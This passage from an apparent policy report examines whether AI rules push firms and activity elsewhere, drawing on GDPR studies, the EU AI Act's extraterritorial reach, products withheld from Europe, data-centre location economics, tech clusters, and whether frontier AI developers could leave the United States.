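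*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of AI patents produced each year in the countries it covered by 10.8%, relative to the trend in other countries. The study used data on 48 countries from 2000 to 2019. It left out places with similarly strict privacy laws, such as Japan and South Korea, because including them would have made the GDPR's effect harder to isolate.

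Yoon and colleagues date the effect from 2011, which they treat as the year the EU announced the law, seven years before it applied. The starting date matters a lot because the following years included the European debt crisis and rapid growth in American and Chinese AI research. They report that the effect persists if they start from 2016 or 2018, but a later date does not remove the influence of the AI boom elsewhere. Jia and colleagues found a significant change in venture deals when the GDPR took effect in 2018, but not when the EU adopted it in 2016, which makes a strong response in 2011 harder to believe.

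The two patent studies also used different patent offices. Tomić and Dragičević counted applications in Europe, and Yoon and colleagues counted American patents. Companies tend to seek protection first in their home market, so each office's data cover its own region's inventors more fully. If this preference is constant, it cancels out in a comparison over time. But if European companies became less interested in American patents during the 2010s, the American data would show a decline in European AI research even though none had occurred.

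#### How all the results could be right

The findings disagree partly because they measure outcomes from different kinds of companies. Large companies file many of the patents, and they can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of products, which a startup with six employees cannot do. A law could therefore reduce the number of startups and the money they raise while patenting continues to grow at established companies.

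The studies also use "decline" in different senses, so their findings can all be true. Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that European patenting did not fall in absolute terms, while the research on startups and venture deals measures changes relative to other places, mainly the United States.

The venture funding studies deserve the most weight, because they examine a law that had taken effect and compare industries that it affected to different degrees. They suggest that the law diverted a moderate amount of American investment and that this effect weakened within two years. The evidence on the AI Act is much weaker, because most of it covers the period before anyone had to comply and so shows only how people reacted to the prospect of the law.

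### Palantir and Colorado's AI law

AI rules should be most likely to drive companies away from US states, because a company can leave a state without leaving the country, its currency or most of its customers. The best-known example is Palantir, a data analysis company that moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026. Its securities filings had cited Colorado's AI law as a possible burden on its business, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026).

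Colorado passed the law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs and healthcare. When Palantir left, it had not yet had to comply, because the legislature had postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026.

The filings are weak evidence that the law caused the move. Public companies have to warn investors about anything that might seriously harm the business, and usually list many risks. Palantir had also already moved its headquarters from California to Denver in 2020, when neither state had a law like this.

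Moving its headquarters would not have exempted Palantir from the law either, because the law applies to companies that do business in Colorado, wherever they are based. Palantir could have avoided some of the cost by employing fewer people there, but moving the headquarters does not by itself cut its Colorado staff.

Broader claims of an exodus from Colorado have similar problems. A chamber of commerce report linked lost jobs to 98 companies that had left the state or decided against it since 2019. That is about 14 a year, and the count begins five years before the AI law. Governor Jared Polis replied that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving. Some companies may still have left because of regulation, but the chamber's total does not show how many.

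The complaints affected the law more clearly than the law affected companies. More than 300 business leaders argued that regulation was harming the state's economy, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the AI law, with support from the US Justice Department. In early May 2026, legislators were considering a bill to replace it with a narrower version that would start later and give companies a chance to correct violations. Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the original law, called the threats to relocate "a scare tactic".

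### Uber's driverless cars

Uber's dispute with California is a clearer case of a rule moving an activity. In December 2016, the company began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit the state required. Uber argued that it didn't need one because an employee sat behind the wheel and could take over. California revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, and the next day Uber put them on a truck to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

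Uber objected to accepting that California's permit rule applied to its cars, and perhaps also to the reports on accidents and human interventions that came with a permit. The permit cost only $150, too little to explain the decision to leave, and about twenty other companies already had one. Moving was easy because the cars were portable and no passengers in San Francisco depended on them. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, so the state lost the tests for only a few months.

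A year later, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver but listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. The crash illustrates why a government may care about where an activity goes as well as how much of it moves, although one crash does not prove that the same tests would have been safer in California.

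Strict permit rules did not keep driverless services out of California in the long run. By 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles as well as Phoenix. Its California services needed permits from two state agencies, while Arizona required much less. A taxi company has to operate where its passengers are, whereas Uber could test its cars on any suitable road.

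## When does access to a large market keep firms under its rules?

Waymo accepted California's permit rules because its passengers were in California. Foreign AI developers have a similar reason to accept European rules, since they want European customers. A jurisdiction has market-access leverage when foreign firms follow its rules so that they can sell there. This leverage should make market-based limits displace less activity than territorial ones. But a firm can also respond to a market-based limit by keeping its product out of the market, as several large companies have done in Europe.

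### Why leaving Europe does not escape the AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider, wherever it is based, that sells an AI system in the EU or puts one into service there. It also applies if people in the EU use the system's output, even when the computers are abroad. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that EU legislators added the output rule to prevent circumvention, as they explained in the Act's introductory text.

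Some products from companies based in Europe fall outside the EU AI Act's main duties. The Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but most of those duties would not apply to a Berlin company that sold such software only to American employers.

The EU AI Act's highest fines, for prohibited uses, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. A company with €10 billion in revenue could therefore owe €700 million, even if only a tenth of its sales were European. It could avoid that risk by leaving the European market, but not by moving its headquarters.

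Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. A company with a 20% profit margin on European sales would need €2 million in sales there to cover a €400,000 bill. That would be a minor expense for a large developer, but a startup with three European customers might stop serving them.

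### Bradford's five conditions

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how EU rules can become worldwide standards without any treaty, and called this the Brussels effect. Bradford argued that the effect requires a large market, a government able to enforce its rules, strict rules, customers who cannot move, and products that are costly to split by region. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, judged the effect likely for parts of the EU's planned AI rules, and likely to be larger than any similar American or Chinese influence. They wrote before ChatGPT's release and before the EU had settled the text of its AI Act.

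The EU clearly has a large market, with about 450 million people and many businesses that buy software, but its ability to enforce the Act is less certain. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave it more powers. But legislators conceded in the same amendment that technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule.

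A firm that sells everywhere will usually design for the large market with the strictest rules. The EU's AI Act is stricter than most countries' rules, but if California required more safety testing than the EU, developers might build their testing programmes around California's law instead.

Consumer protection rules are harder to avoid than a tax on financial trades, because a bank can trade elsewhere, while few consumers will move abroad to get a better chatbot. Companies that use AI internally have more freedom, since some can shift the work to a foreign office.

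AI fits the last condition least well. A developer can usually tell where a customer is from their internet address or payment card, and can switch off a feature there. It can't limit a training rule to one market in this way, because the same model usually serves every market. Suppose a model costs €1 billion to train, and an EU rule on training data adds €20 million. Training a second model for the EU would cost far more than €20 million, so the developer would apply the rule to the model it sells everywhere. But if the EU required a warning on every AI-generated image, and the developer feared that showing it elsewhere would lose €50 million in sales, it would show the warning only in the EU.

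### Complying in Europe or everywhere

The displacement rate depends heavily on whether a firm complies only in Europe or worldwide. Suppose a rule reduces the use of a risky feature by 100 units in Europe. If the developer disables the feature only there and nothing else changes, the displacement rate is zero. If the developer removes it worldwide and use outside Europe falls by 300 units, the rate is −300%.

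After the EU required a common charging port, Apple switched its phones to USB-C worldwide. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use this example but doubt that AI will follow the same pattern, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and economic independence. OpenAI's governance framework addresses both the EU's code of practice and California's law, which suggests that developers combine some compliance work, but it doesn't show that EU rules changed what OpenAI does for customers elsewhere.

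Other governments can also spread a rule by copying it. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) found that by the end of 2024, 71 of 158 countries had laws on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the GDPR. The 71 include all 27 EU members, and some of the others, such as China and Russia, had their own reasons for keeping data at home. Even so, a company that leaves Europe to avoid the GDPR has fewer places to go than it did in 2018.

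### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Google, Meta and Apple have all released AI products in Europe later than elsewhere, or withheld them.

| Product | Release outside the EU | Release in the EU | Main dispute or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in 180 countries | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023, in the US | March 2025 | Training on Europeans' public posts |
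| Llama 3.2 models that interpret images (Meta) | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads (Apple) | Announced in June 2026 for later that year | No date given in June 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

These disputes were mainly about data protection and competition law, so they are poor evidence about the AI Act, but they show how large companies respond to market-based rules in general. None of the three companies left Europe, and three of the five products arrived after delays of two to eighteen months.

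The delays can also look more harmful than they were. Apple released Apple Intelligence on European iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have waited until then to use it in their own language regardless of what the EU did.

Meta's Llama licence affected European developers more than European consumers. It barred developers in Europe from building on the image models but let people there use products that others had built with them. An American startup could therefore sell Europeans a service that a startup in Lyon could not legally create, which gives founders a reason to locate outside the EU. Meta imposed this restriction in response to European rules, but the rules did not require it.

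It is hard to assign blame for the delay of Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant, in the EU. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators' reading of the Digital Markets Act would force it to give rival assistants access to users' messages, files and purchases without proper safeguards. Apple says the European Commission refused its offer to build a secure intermediary for rivals and phase it in over 18 months. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. By July the two sides were holding talks that the Commission called constructive, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*.

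Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, so it was prepared to split the product by device as well as by region. It also said developers in the EU would not be able to test the new features for their iPhone apps. If the dispute lasts, some may do that testing elsewhere.

Withholding a feature costs a company far less than leaving a market. If Apple withheld Siri AI in Europe, it would still sell iPhones there and would lose only the sales that depended on the feature. A threat to withhold a feature is therefore more believable than a threat to leave, and disappointed customers may pressure regulators. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is delaying because compliance is difficult or because it hopes to weaken the rule.

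When a company withholds a product, its customers may turn to competitors in the same market. An iPhone owner in Madrid can install another company's assistant, which also has to follow EU law. The rule then changes which companies supply Europeans with AI, but the activity stays under EU law.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A limit that relies on market access also depends on keeping customers from reaching a blocked product. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

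The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban using the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found a rise in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location, and in Google searches for tools that get around blocks.

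Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT by hiding their location. The evidence is indirect because programmers could also have recovered from losing access by switching to another AI tool or returning to their old methods. A bank or hospital would find it harder to rely on hiding its location, since it needs contracts and technical support and may face an audit.

Users who got around the block made the ban less effective, but they were still in Italy, so the activity did not really move abroad. OpenAI still changed its service within a month, even though Italy has only about 60 million people. The threat of similar action by other European regulators may have given OpenAI a stronger reason to settle than the loss of Italian users did.

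### How data laws can draw computing inwards

Some market-based rules may attract activity to the places that adopt them. A law that restricts sending personal data abroad gives companies a reason to process the data within the country, which may require more data centres there. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested this with records of data centre openings and closures in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024.

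Kässi and Lehdonvirta used an AI model to rate each country's law from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (the government must approve every transfer). A human reviewer independently rated 20 of the laws and gave each the same rating as the model. They then compared the 71 countries that adopted a law rated 4 (the GDPR's level) or higher with countries that had not, or had not yet, adopted one. They used a version of difference-in-differences designed for laws that take effect at different times.

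| Group of countries | Extra data centres a year after a strict law | Change from the earlier average | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 0.68 | +21% | No |
| Industries closer to final consumers | 1.33 | +33% | Yes |
| Industries further from final consumers | 0.08 | +3% | No |
| Larger economies | 1.05 | +22% | Weakly |
| Smaller economies | 0.01 | Close to zero | No |

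Most countries showed no measurable response. The increase of about a third occurred in countries whose industries tend to sell to consumers rather than supply materials and parts to other firms. This makes sense if retailers and banks hold more personal data than steelworks do.

Several checks suggest that the laws caused the increase. Openings followed similar trends before the laws, and stricter laws had larger effects. The number of cryptocurrency data centres, which handle little personal data, did not increase in response to the laws. It probably would have if the cause had been general government support for the industry introduced alongside them.

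The result for consumer-facing economies is still uncertain. Testing many groups produces some significant results by chance, and after Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in the main data (p = 0.18). It became clearly significant when they limited the influence of extreme values (p = 0.001). Their estimate for electrical capacity is surprisingly large, an extra 78.7 MW a year compared with an earlier average of 17.3 MW, partly because each site's later expansions are counted in the year it opened.

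Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no matching fall in openings in nearby countries, which suggests that the new sites were not diverted from those countries. They say this test would detect a shift from Germany to Ireland, but the United Nations regions they used put Germany in Western Europe and Ireland in Northern Europe. The test also can't detect a shift from the United States to Europe. They consider long-distance moves unlikely because distance slows the service, but not all computing needs a fast response.

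#### Less computing in total, but more at home

Kässi and Lehdonvirta also offer a model of how a law can reduce the total amount of computing while increasing the amount at home. In it, foreign computing is cheaper, but the law requires firms to do at least a share *ω* of their computing in the country. The average price of a unit is then

average price = foreign price + *ω* × (home price − foreign price)

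A stricter law raises *ω*, which raises the average price of computing, so firms buy less of it. But they have to buy a larger share of it at home.

Suppose a firm uses 100 units of computing, 20 of them at home. A unit costs €1 abroad and €1.20 at home, so the average price is €1.04. A new law requires the firm to do half of its computing at home, which raises the average to €1.10. If each 1% rise in price reduces use by about 2%, the firm's total falls to about 89 units. Half of that is at home, so computing at home rises from 20 units to about 45, while computing abroad falls from 80 to about 45.

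The result reverses if computing at home is very expensive. At €5 a unit, the same law would raise the average price from €1.80 to €3.00. The firm's total would fall to 36 units, and the 18 at home would be fewer than before the law. This may help explain why Kässi and Lehdonvirta found larger increases in countries that generate a lot of electricity, where power is probably cheaper.

In the example with cheap home computing, the country gains data centres and other countries lose business, the opposite of what critics of unilateral limits predict. But the country's firms pay higher prices and get less computing. The effect also applies more to data centres that handle customers' requests than to those that train the most advanced models. Training needs specialised chips that many countries can't easily obtain, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that data laws may leave firms just as dependent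 on foreign computers for training.

### Where the leverage runs out

A country with a small market has little leverage over developers, because they will withdraw if complying costs more than they earn there. It can reduce the risk of withdrawal by copying the rules of a larger market, because developers who already comply there would have little extra to do. But it has less room to set rules stricter than those of its larger neighbours.

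A government also has little leverage over models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act applies only if there is some connection to the EU, such as a sale there or output that people there use. A Californian developer that uses a powerful model only to help its own researchers may have no such connection. The Act also exempts AI that is developed and used solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues observe that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. If the danger comes from the model's use inside the laboratory, or from its theft, the harm could reach the EU even though the EU had no power over the developer.

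A developer that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained files anyone can download, earns little directly from European users, so it loses little if the EU excludes it. Copies will also remain online after the developer withdraws the original. The EU can still regulate a European hospital or employer that uses the model, but it will have more trouble reaching someone who runs a copy at home. The Act exempts some open-source AI from some or all of its duties, but not general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk.

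Companies may also arrange their business to fall outside the rules while still serving Europeans. Yew and colleagues describe a company that runs its AI abroad and has an employee there read the results before sending a decision to the EU. The company could argue that Europeans receive a human decision rather than an AI system's output. If the employee approves nearly everything the system recommends, Europeans face much the same risk as before.

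Developers might also train their models outside the EU while continuing to sell there. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training abroad. A law that applies to firms because they sell in a market can still have a territorial gap of this kind, and here it would be easy for developers to move their training.

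These are mostly predictions, because the Act is too new for Yew and colleagues to have found many examples. Courts may also reject such arguments. When Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover processing photographs on distant servers, a federal court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state.

### How competition between governments could end

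Lancieri and colleagues treat AI regulation as a game in which governments set rules and companies decide how to respond. Within one country, the government may decide not to regulate, or companies may comply, partly evade the rules or withdraw. Between countries, they describe four possible outcomes:

- Multiple local regimes: countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, while companies go on operating across borders.
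- International harmonisation: governments agree on common or compatible rules, which leaves companies with less to gain by moving.
- Unilateral imposition: one powerful market's rules become the worldwide standard, as in the Brussels effect.
- Global fragmentation: countries insist on their own rules even if companies have to make separate products or abandon some markets.

Lancieri and colleagues consider a worldwide Brussels effect or full harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect governments to protect their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where it clearly benefits them. They also warn that rules could converge because companies persuade governments everywhere to weaken them.

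The forecast seems reasonable, but the products that companies withheld from Europe are only weak evidence for fragmentation. Bard, Meta AI and Apple Intelligence all reached the EU later, sometimes with changes, which is closer to the first outcome than to the last.

### How firmly the EU has kept to its own law

A large market can keep companies under its rules only if they expect those rules to last. The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, and they took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the duties for high-risk systems had been due to apply six days later.

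Mondaq reports that the amendment postponed those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. AI built into regulated products got an extra 12 months. Legislators said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. They also mentioned competitiveness, but the amendment is not clear evidence that companies had left or that the EU was copying a rival with looser rules.

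The EU also made parts of the Act stricter. It banned AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They also cover systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, so they apply to some general image generators as well as specialised "nudification" apps.

The EU weakened only one rule already in force, although the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says it rolled back none. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. Under the amendment, they need only take measures to support such knowledge. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which date from August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). It therefore gave the most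 relief to companies that sell or use high-risk systems, and much less to the developers of the largest models.

The postponement may still weaken the EU's leverage over high-risk AI. A company that paid to comply by August 2026 gained little over a competitor that waited, so some companies may now put off compliance again in the hope of another extension before December 2027.

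## What ties AI developers to the places where they are?

A company that wants American customers has to follow the US rules that apply to products sold there, but it could serve those customers from Vancouver. Several of the leading developers still have their main laboratories in and around San Francisco, one of the most expensive places in the country, because they gain from being near workers, investors and one another. They would also need the US government's cooperation to leave the country, and they might not get it.

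### Why firms in one industry gather

Economists usually explain agglomeration, the clustering of companies in one place, with causes that Alfred Marshall described in 1890. One is a shared pool of workers. A San Francisco laboratory that needs an expert in training very large models can hire one from a nearby competitor. The expert can also take a job at a risky startup, knowing there are other local employers if it fails. An isolated company would have to persuade people to move and pay them extra for the risk of losing a job with no other employers nearby.

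Suppliers and investors also gather where they have many customers. A lawyer or a venture capital fund can specialise in AI only if there are enough AI companies to work with. Some European founders move their headquarters partly because American investors want startups close by.

Marshall also thought that ideas spread between people who work near each other, so that "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries". An engineer may learn over dinner that a rival has abandoned a method, and save months of work.

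### How much a cluster is worth

In 2021 the economist Enrico Moretti published a leading estimate of these gains, using American patents filed between 1971 and 2007. Each doubling of cluster size was associated with about 5% more patents per inventor.

Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors*, found serious errors in the two tests Moretti used to show that cluster size caused the difference. One test followed inventors who moved between cities. If cluster size affects output, their output should change when they move to a larger cluster. Moretti's model did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving, and Wiebe found no effect with a model that did. The other test predicted each cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors in other cities, to rule out causes such as local subsidies. Because of a coding error, Moretti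 calculated some of those changes between cities instead of over time within a city. The corrected result was not statistically significant.

The *American Economic Review*, which published the original study, has accepted Wiebe's comment. Productive inventors may simply prefer large clusters. But Wiebe notes that errors in the data on who moved could also hide a real effect. Wiebe adds in *Moretti replication published in AER* that patents from larger clusters seem to be lower quality once the citation analysis is corrected, so even a real increase in patents might overstate the gain.

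*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) provides newer evidence for a causal effect. Murata and Nakajima studied what happened to local American inventors between 1977 and 2009 when an inventor from the most productive 5% moved to their area. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used only the moves that differences in state income tax would predict. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners and some of its best inventors leave for California, the tax rise is unlikely to affect Californian inventors in any other way.

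Each additional top inventor who arrived raised local inventors' patenting by 6%. The increase was 4% among local inventors who had neither shared an employer nor patented jointly with the newcomers, which suggests that ideas spread between firms. But an average area received only one top inventor every two to three years, while the area around Santa Clara in Silicon Valley received about 22 a year. Each of those 22 is unlikely to have raised patenting by 6%, so the estimate probably describes smaller places better.

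Murata and Nakajima's method also depends on top inventors moving in response to taxes, so the people who make a cluster valuable are somewhat mobile themselves, at least between American states.

Patents are only indirect evidence of whether clusters keep firms in place. *Do Agglomeration Economies Reduce the Sensitivity of Firm Location to Tax Differentials?* (Brülhart, Jametti and Schmidheiny, 2012) tested this directly by comparing where new firms opened in Switzerland, where each municipality has to tax all industries at the same rate. Firms in the most clustered fifth of industries were less than half as responsive to tax differences as those in the least clustered fifth. In an example from LSE's *Firms in clustered industries are prepared to pay higher taxes* (2013), a one-percentage-point tax cut would attract 0.051 additional software firms to a municipality but only 0.023 watchmakers.

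A Swiss firm can often move to a cheaper municipality without going far from its cluster. Clusters may therefore deter moves abroad more than these results suggest.

### Where AI staff, money and computing are

Most AI workers in the United States and Canada are outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area had 98,699 in June 2026, more than any other North American metropolitan area, but that was 13% of the two countries' 751,000, according to CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026). New York had 67,949. The Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C. together had 37% of American AI jobs. The Bay Area's share is shrinking, because it added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, an increase of about a quarter, while the total for the two countries grew by 45%. But many of the new jobs elsewhere probably involve using AI instead of developing it.

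Funding is much more concentrated. In 2025, Bay Area companies received $126 billion, or 60% of the world's venture funding for AI, in 22% of the deals, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026). A few companies account for much of this. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that deals of at least $100 million supplied 77% of all AI funding. Among startups that use the equity-management company Carta, the Bay Area's share was lower, at 51.5% in the year to June 2026, according to SaaStr's *The Bay Area Now Takes 51% of Every AI Venture Dollar*.

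About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But the largest American data centres are not near the AI developers' laboratories. OpenAI uses one in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses one in New Carlisle, Indiana. Developers can therefore move their computing without moving their permanent staff.

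The American lead in AI researchers may also be shrinking. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The country still has by far the most AI researchers, but a cluster that stops attracting newcomers gradually loses one of its advantages.

### What data centres need

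Data centres depend more on getting electricity quickly than on a local pool of specialists. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries and estimated it at about $10 billion in the United States.

| Change affecting a 100 MW data centre in the US | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
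| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | About $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because the data centre could be earning nearly $200 million a month. A cheap rule that adds a year to construction can therefore drive away more data centres than an expensive rule that causes no delay. If New York's pause lasts a year, waiting it out would cost the developer of a 100 MW project about 5.5% of the project's value, which is a strong reason to build in another state instead.

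The United States ranked second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. Germany came last, with a typical wait of 42 months compared with 24 in the United States. Even with an extra year's delay, an American developer would get a data centre running sooner at home than in Germany.

The main ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. The UAE falls to sixth in a scenario where a long war delays Emirati projects by a year and raises their construction and insurance costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the general pattern more reliable than any single figure, because companies keep much of the relevant data secret. Delays would also cost less if the price of renting AI chips fell sharply.

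### How several small rules can tip a firm

Suppose a firm produces 10% more in its cluster than it could elsewhere. Moretti's estimate would imply roughly this gain if the cluster were four times as large as the alternative. If a rule reduces the firm's output by 3%, it still produces about 7% more by staying, so it complies.

Three such rules cost the firm 9%, and it still stays. A fourth raises the cost to 12%, and the firm leaves if moving costs less than the 2% it would save. The fourth rule then seems to have driven the firm out, although it costs no more than the others and would not have done so alone. A legislature that assesses each rule separately could easily overlook their combined effect.

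The departure of other firms can have the same effect. Suppose the cluster has 100 similar firms, and each contributes a hundredth of the 10% advantage. If 15 of them close for unrelated reasons, the advantage falls to 8.5%. Rules costing 9% would not have driven the other 85 away before, but now those firms would do better elsewhere, and each one that leaves gives the rest more reason to follow. If they all settle in the same foreign city, that city gains the advantage. No firm would then want to return alone, even if the first country repealed all its rules.

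Baldwin and Krugman (2002) reached similar conclusions about taxes in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*. In their model, an established industrial region can charge higher taxes than its rivals without losing firms, as long as the extra tax is less than the value of the region's advantages. If the tax goes too high, capital leaves and may never come back. They point out that between 1965 and 2000, even as European trade barriers fell, corporate tax revenue remained a larger share of the economy in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece.

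The film estimates are therefore a poor guide for clusters, because they assume that each percentage point of cost has the same effect. A cluster might lose almost nothing as costs rise by several points, then lose much of its industry after one more. Real firms differ in how much they gain from their location, so the change would probably be less sudden than in the example, but it could still be hard to reverse.

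### Could a leading developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also published, considers a company that wants to escape the American government's control entirely. The president could use existing powers to stop it without asking Congress. AI chips are subject to export controls, and taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions with foreign interests in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The government could use this law to stop the company from transferring its money or trained models.

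A company could not easily evade these controls in secret. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, while a leading developer would need millions. Many chips do get past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. But a well-known company moving hundreds of employees would attract much more attention than a smuggler.

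Most leading AI developers use chips that belong to others, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built for Anthropic contained 1.3 million of these chips by January 2026. If Anthropic left the United States against the government's wishes, the government could order Amazon to cut off its access to chips, even those in other countries.

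A departing company could also lose its American investors and bank accounts. Foreign banks that do business in the United States would probably refuse to serve it, so even paying salaries would be difficult. Moving to a friendly country might not help, because the US government has pressured its allies before, for example by threatening to sanction European companies that traded with Iran.

Redwood's essay predicts that the government would use these powers because both parties regard AI as important to national security. A leading developer's departure would be huge news and would put strong pressure on the president to respond. The argument is convincing for a company that tries to leave quickly and completely over the president's objections, but other kinds of departure would be harder to stop.

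### Where the controls are weaker

One objection is that the US government has been willing to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, so it may not be very protective of American AI. According to the essay, however, chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and make other countries depend on American technology, while a developer's departure would do neither. The government can also tighten chip sales later, but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. A president would therefore have good reasons to intervene, but might still choose not to.

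The president's attitude to the limit could decide whether AI companies can leave the country. If Congress adopted a limit over the president's objections, the president might let companies leave and blame Congress. A president who supported the limit would have strong reason to block them. Export controls also don't stop a company from moving from California to Texas, so a state that regulates AI has to rely on its industry cluster and its market to keep developers.

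American developers are also using or planning data centres abroad, such as OpenAI's Stargate project in the UAE. The US government can still put pressure on these developers and their suppliers, but data centres abroad let the developers avoid a purely territorial limit on training in the United States without moving their headquarters or staff.

A gradual shift would be harder to stop than a sudden exit. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity, all in the United States, then grows at that rate and puts half of its new capacity abroad. After one year it has 330 units, 115 of them abroad. After two years it has 1,089, about 45% of them abroad, without having removed any chips from American data centres.

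According to Redwood's essay, even gradual moves would provoke a backlash. The government could refuse export licences for the new chips, but it would first have to decide that an ordinary-looking investment was really an attempt to leave. The Biden administration wrote a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. The government has since rescinded the rule, which would have allowed the shift in this example anyway. For computing, investment diversion is therefore much more likely than relocation.

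### If AI replaces the specialists

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will weaken firms' ties to particular places. Companies now need to be where skilled people want to live, but AI systems can do the same work in any data centre with enough computing power. As AI takes over more of this work, firms will be freer to choose places with cheap electricity, plenty of computing and favourable laws. Governments may then compete harder for firms by loosening regulations.

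The magazine compares this with companies that have moved their legal registration out of Delaware since the state made it easier to leave. Tesla and SpaceX, for example, reincorporated in Texas. These moves show that companies respond when leaving becomes easier, but they are weak evidence about laboratories, because a company can change its registration without moving staff.

A firm may have less reason to stay in a cluster if AI reduces the share of its costs that goes to salaries. Suppose being in the cluster makes the firm's staff 10% more productive, and salaries are 40% of its costs. The advantage is then worth about 4% of total costs, enough to outweigh a local rule that adds 3%. If AI reduces salaries to 10% of costs, the same advantage is worth only about 1%, and the firm has a reason to leave.

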